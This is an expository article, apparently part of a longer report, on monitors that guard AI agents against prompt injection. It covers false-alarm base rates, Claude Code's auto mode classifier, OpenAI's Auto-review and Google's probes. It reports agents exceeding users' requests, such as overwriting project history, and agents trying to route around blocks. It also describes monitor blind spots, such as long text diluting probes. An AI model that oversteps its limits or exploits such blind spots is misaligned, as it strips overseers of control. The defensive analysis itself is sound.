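The share of a monitor's alarms that are real depends partly on how common attacks are, so test scores alone do not show what that share will be in use. In DriftNet's test set, 45 percent of the runs were hijacked, and 98 percent of the monitor's alarms were correct. Real logs probably contain far fewer hijacked runs, so most alarms there could be false.

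### Rare attacks and repeated checks

Let π be the share of runs that an attacker has hijacked, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is

π · r / ( π · r + (1 − π) · f )

DriftNet flagged 98.5 percent of hijacked runs and 1.5 percent of ordinary clean runs. If one run in 10,000 is hijacked, then out of a million runs it would flag about 98 of the 100 hijacked ones and about 15,000 clean ones. Only about 0.6 percent of its alarms would be real.

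| Share of runs hijacked | Share of alarms that are real | False alarms for each real one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 39% | 1.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 15 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 155 |

The true share is unknown and surely differs between applications. OpenAI reported in *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) that, as of November 2025, it had not seen attackers adopt prompt injection on a significant scale.

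Raising DriftNet's threshold would barely reduce its false alarms. Pinjari and Saint-Germain report that 12 of the 14, including those on harmless lookalikes, had a predicted probability above 0.99. If one run in 10,000 is hijacked, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01 percent for half of all alarms to be real. Showing that a detector achieves this rate would take about 30,000 clean runs without a false alarm, and DriftNet's test had 525.

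The false-alarm rate also depends on the agent's work. Among runs that nobody had hijacked, DriftNet flagged 3.9 percent of the web-browsing runs but only 0.5 percent of the banking runs. DriftNet treats opening outside addresses as one sign of hijacking, but an agent that browses the web has many legitimate reasons to open them.

A monitor that checks every step has more chances to be wrong. With a false-positive rate of 1 percent per step and independent errors, the probability of at least one false alarm in 100 steps is

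1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

Keeping this probability at 5 percent would require a false alarm rate of about 0.05 percent per step. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, because an unusual but legitimate task can look suspicious at many steps in a row. Clustering leaves more runs free of false alarms, but the average is still one per 100 steps.

The monitor could instead raise an alarm only after several high scores in a row, as BehaviorGuard does. This reduces false alarms but increases the delay.

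### A probe and a classifier in Claude Code

Claude Code is a coding agent that edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. Users originally had to approve most of these actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a replacement for these approvals that combines a scanner for incoming text with a monitor for outgoing actions.

The scanner, which Anthropic calls a probe, checks files, web pages and other tool results before the agent reads them. If a result looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the agent still receives it, but the probe adds a warning to distrust it and keep to the user's request.

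The monitor is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the version described, that checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project before they run. Many actions skip this check, including file reads, which change nothing, and edits inside the project, which users can review and undo through version control.

The first stage answers only yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage receives the same input and reasons in writing before it decides. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs only occasionally.

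The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's reasoning or the tool results. The agent therefore cannot use its reasoning to make a dangerous command look safe to the classifier, and text planted in the tool results cannot reach the classifier directly. If a file tells the agent to send the user's passwords to a website, the classifier can flag the tool call that sends them without having read the file.

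The classifier does not see the agent's reasoning or tool results, so if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot check whether the agent found the job number in a search or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation partly because adding the reasoning and tool results had made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

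Delegated work needs extra checks. When the main agent gives a task to a second agent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so anything it asks for looks authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task at handover. When the second agent returns its work, the classifier also reviews that agent's actions, in case something the agent read has hijacked it.

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions.

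| Actions | Number | Error measured | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that exceeded the user's request | 52 | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95 percent of the first stage's false alarms but lets more of the dangerous actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not authorised it to overwrite the project's history.

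None of the three tests measures the probe's performance. The artificial attempts to send data out are the most relevant to prompt injection, because attackers often want to steal data. But they test only whether the classifier recognises a harmful command, not whether planted text can steer the agent towards one that looks harmless. The 52 real cases involved no attacker, only an agent that was trying too hard to help. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9 and 30 percent.

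At a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent per action, 100 independent checks would give a 33 percent chance of at least one wrongful block. Auto mode limits the disruption from such errors. The agent receives the refusal as a tool result, with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the system turns to the user, or ends the run if no user is present.

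### Compared with a human reviewer

A careful person would probably catch more than this classifier, but users do not examine every request carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests. They reject 39 percent of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they do seem to pay attention to rarer, more substantial decisions.

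To compare human review with auto mode, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 percent of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89 percent. In 800 cases auto mode blocked a command that the tester approved, and in six cases the tester refused a command that auto mode allowed.

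The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 percent early in the session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. A monitor that sends 155 false alarms for each real one would probably have the same effect on the person reviewing them.

The testers had less to lose in a test environment than people working on their own code, so they might have been less careful. The experiment also measured only how many dangerous commands each side caught. It provides little evidence about prompt injection in particular, because the researchers wrote the command into the request instead of using planted text to deceive the agent.

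Anthropic also had the safety company Apollo Research insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never received. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

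### Zero successes in 72 scenarios

Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator commissioned by Anthropic, tested auto mode against prompt injection. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with attacks aimed at harm such as data theft or fraud. According to Anthropic, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with auto mode, and the same was true of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

Zero successes across 72 scenarios is compatible with a true vulnerability rate of about 4 percent. If 4 percent of similar scenarios were vulnerable, a sample of 72 would contain no vulnerable one about 5 percent of the time, since 0.96⁷² is 0.053. Counting all 720 attempts would wrongly give a much lower upper limit, because the ten attempts at each scenario are not independent.

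The attacks were also optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, not Opus 5 or auto mode. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) relays a security researcher's later report that attacks outside this set succeeded.

Auto mode accounts for little of the zero success rate, because the same attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09 percent of the time on average with the permission checks switched off. The test is more informative about a rival monitor, OpenAI's Auto-review. It reduced the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.0 to 5.8 percent, although OpenAI has since released a newer version.

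The effect of Anthropic's monitors is easier to see in models that are easier to hijack. The next table shows the share of hijacking attempts that succeeded in tests from the system card for Claude Opus 5, where Anthropic describes the model's safety evaluations. In the computer-use test, the agent operates a graphical interface. All models reasoned in writing before they acted.

| Test | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
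|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, probes only | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Coding, probes only | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Computer use, probes only | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% |
| Computer use, probes only | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.25% |
| Browser, auto mode | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Browser, auto mode | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| Browser, auto mode | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |

The probes alone helped a good deal in coding but much less in computer use. Auto mode, which also blocks actions, stopped nearly all attacks in the browser test. The scenarios and attackers differed between tests, so the table cannot show how much of this improvement came from blocking. In the coding test, the attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios, but against earlier models.

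Two versions of a safeguard can differ greatly in effectiveness. In an earlier browser test by Anthropic, an adaptive attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 8.0 percent of the time without safeguards, 7.6 percent with the old ones and 1.4 percent with improved ones.

### Monitors at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that restricts its access to files and the network, and it must request permission for anything outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that decides on these requests in place of the user. According to OpenAI, this second agent receives the planned action and recent context, and can allow a risky action if the user has clearly authorised it.

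In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

The sandbox keeps false alarms down by reducing the number of actions the reviewer has to judge. Even if all seven refusals were mistakes, the reviewer would have wrongly refused about 1 percent of the actions it reviewed and 0.07 percent of all actions. Over 100 independent actions, the chance of at least one wrongful refusal would be about 7 percent, compared with 62 percent if the reviewer judged every action with the same error rate per review.

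On artificial cases, the reviewer refused 99.3 percent of actions caused by prompt injection and 90.3 percent of those where the agent exceeded its instructions. The first figure covers running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. When Trębacz and colleagues included deletions and data tampering, that figure fell to 90.2 percent, though they considered many of the additional misses too minor to block. Human and automated testers also misled the reviewer into approving commands. The reviewer never checks what the agent does inside the sandbox.

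OpenAI trained an automated attacker to test its browser agent with planted instructions in a simulator. The attacker learns from the agent's full response. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that the company uses the successful attacks to retrain the agent and improve its monitoring. OpenAI expects that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, will probably never be fully solved.

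Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed published account of a deployed probe. Its probes are meant to detect users who ask for help with cyberattacks, whereas in a prompt injection the user is the victim. The engineering problems are similar, however, because both kinds of monitor must process a great deal of harmless text using little compute.

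One of these problems is the length of the text. A simple probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose 20 harmful tokens score 5 each and all others score −1. The average is 2 in a text of 40 tokens but −0.99 in one of 10,000, so the probe misses the harmful passage in the longer text. One of the new probes learns several scores for each token, takes the highest value of each score across the text, and adds these values together, so harmless text does not dilute the signal. A probe that averages could miss instructions planted in a long document for the same reason.

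The probe also works with a language model. The system passes requests with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends only the uncertain cases to the language model. One such combination made fewer errors than the language model alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of the error rates, with the most weight on false alarms for ordinary requests. Their methods did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

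PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions Microsoft's detector Prompt Shields, which works with the company's security software, Defender for Cloud. Microsoft has also developed FIDES, which controls where information can flow instead of trying to recognise attacks.

Companies' figures are hard to compare. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI reported a score for GPT-5.5's resistance to known attacks on one type of connection to outside services, while Anthropic reported success rates in several settings.

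### Choosing a response

How sure a monitor should be before it acts depends on what the response costs. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, H the harm that the response would prevent if it is, and C the cost of responding. Responding is worthwhile when

p · H > C, or p > C / H

The following invented figures apply this to an attack that would cause $1,000 of damage.

| Response | Cost | Harm prevented | Worthwhile when p exceeds |
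|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the agent | $0.10 | $500 | 0.02% |
| Block the action and let the agent continue | $0.50 | $950 | 0.05% |
| Ask an attentive person | $2 | $600 | 0.3% |
| End the run | $20 | $1,000 | 2% |
| Undo the run's actions afterwards | $100 | $300 | 33% |

If 0.64 percent of alarms are real, an alarm would justify only the first three of the five responses. Blocking has the highest expected benefit, at 0.0064 × $950 − $0.50, or about $5.60 per alarm. A detector whose alarms are mostly false can therefore be useful if the response to them is cheap.

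Warnings are easy to add, but Dong and colleagues' agent completed fewer ordinary tasks when they inserted a warning about injections at every turn instead of only after an alarm. A warning also leaves the decision to the agent that the attacker is trying to hijack.

After a block, the agent may try to reach the same goal by another route. Trębacz and colleagues watch for attempts to game the reviewer and stop a run after repeated refusals. A company can also remove all of the agent's discretion over especially harmful actions. For example, auto mode's classifier is never supposed to approve sending secrets outside, so users who want to do this have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

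Asking a person is less useful if the person approves everything. If reviewers caught only 13.6 percent of attacks, as the paid testers did, the harm prevented in the example would fall from $600 to $136. The probability needed to justify asking would rise to 1.5 percent, so asking would no longer be worthwhile after an alarm that is real 0.6 percent of the time. Companies can save people's attention by asking only about the few actions that matter most. ChatGPT's agent asks for confirmation before it completes a purchase and pauses on sensitive sites when the user switches to another tab.

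To undo an agent's action, an operator needs a record of it, such as a log with DriftNet's labels, and a way to reverse it. The operator can restore a file from version control but cannot recall an email that someone has read, and a bank may not recover a transfer. An alarm raised after the agent acts can still help if it arrives while a payment is pending.

A moving machine often cannot stop and wait for an alarm to be checked. If a monitor only blocked the lander's engine commands, the craft would fall. The monitor can instead switch to a simpler, thoroughly tested controller, for example one that only keeps the craft upright and slows its descent. That controller needs readings the attacker cannot falsify, or it will respond to the same false height as the original policy.

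The switch also has to come early enough. PEDM's alarms in the lander tests came so late on average that the craft might already have crashed. High above the pad, a needless switch would waste a little fuel or cause a missed landing. Near the ground there is less time to recover from an attack, so the threshold should be lower there. But touchdown is also hard to predict, so a lower threshold would produce more false alarms during normal landings.
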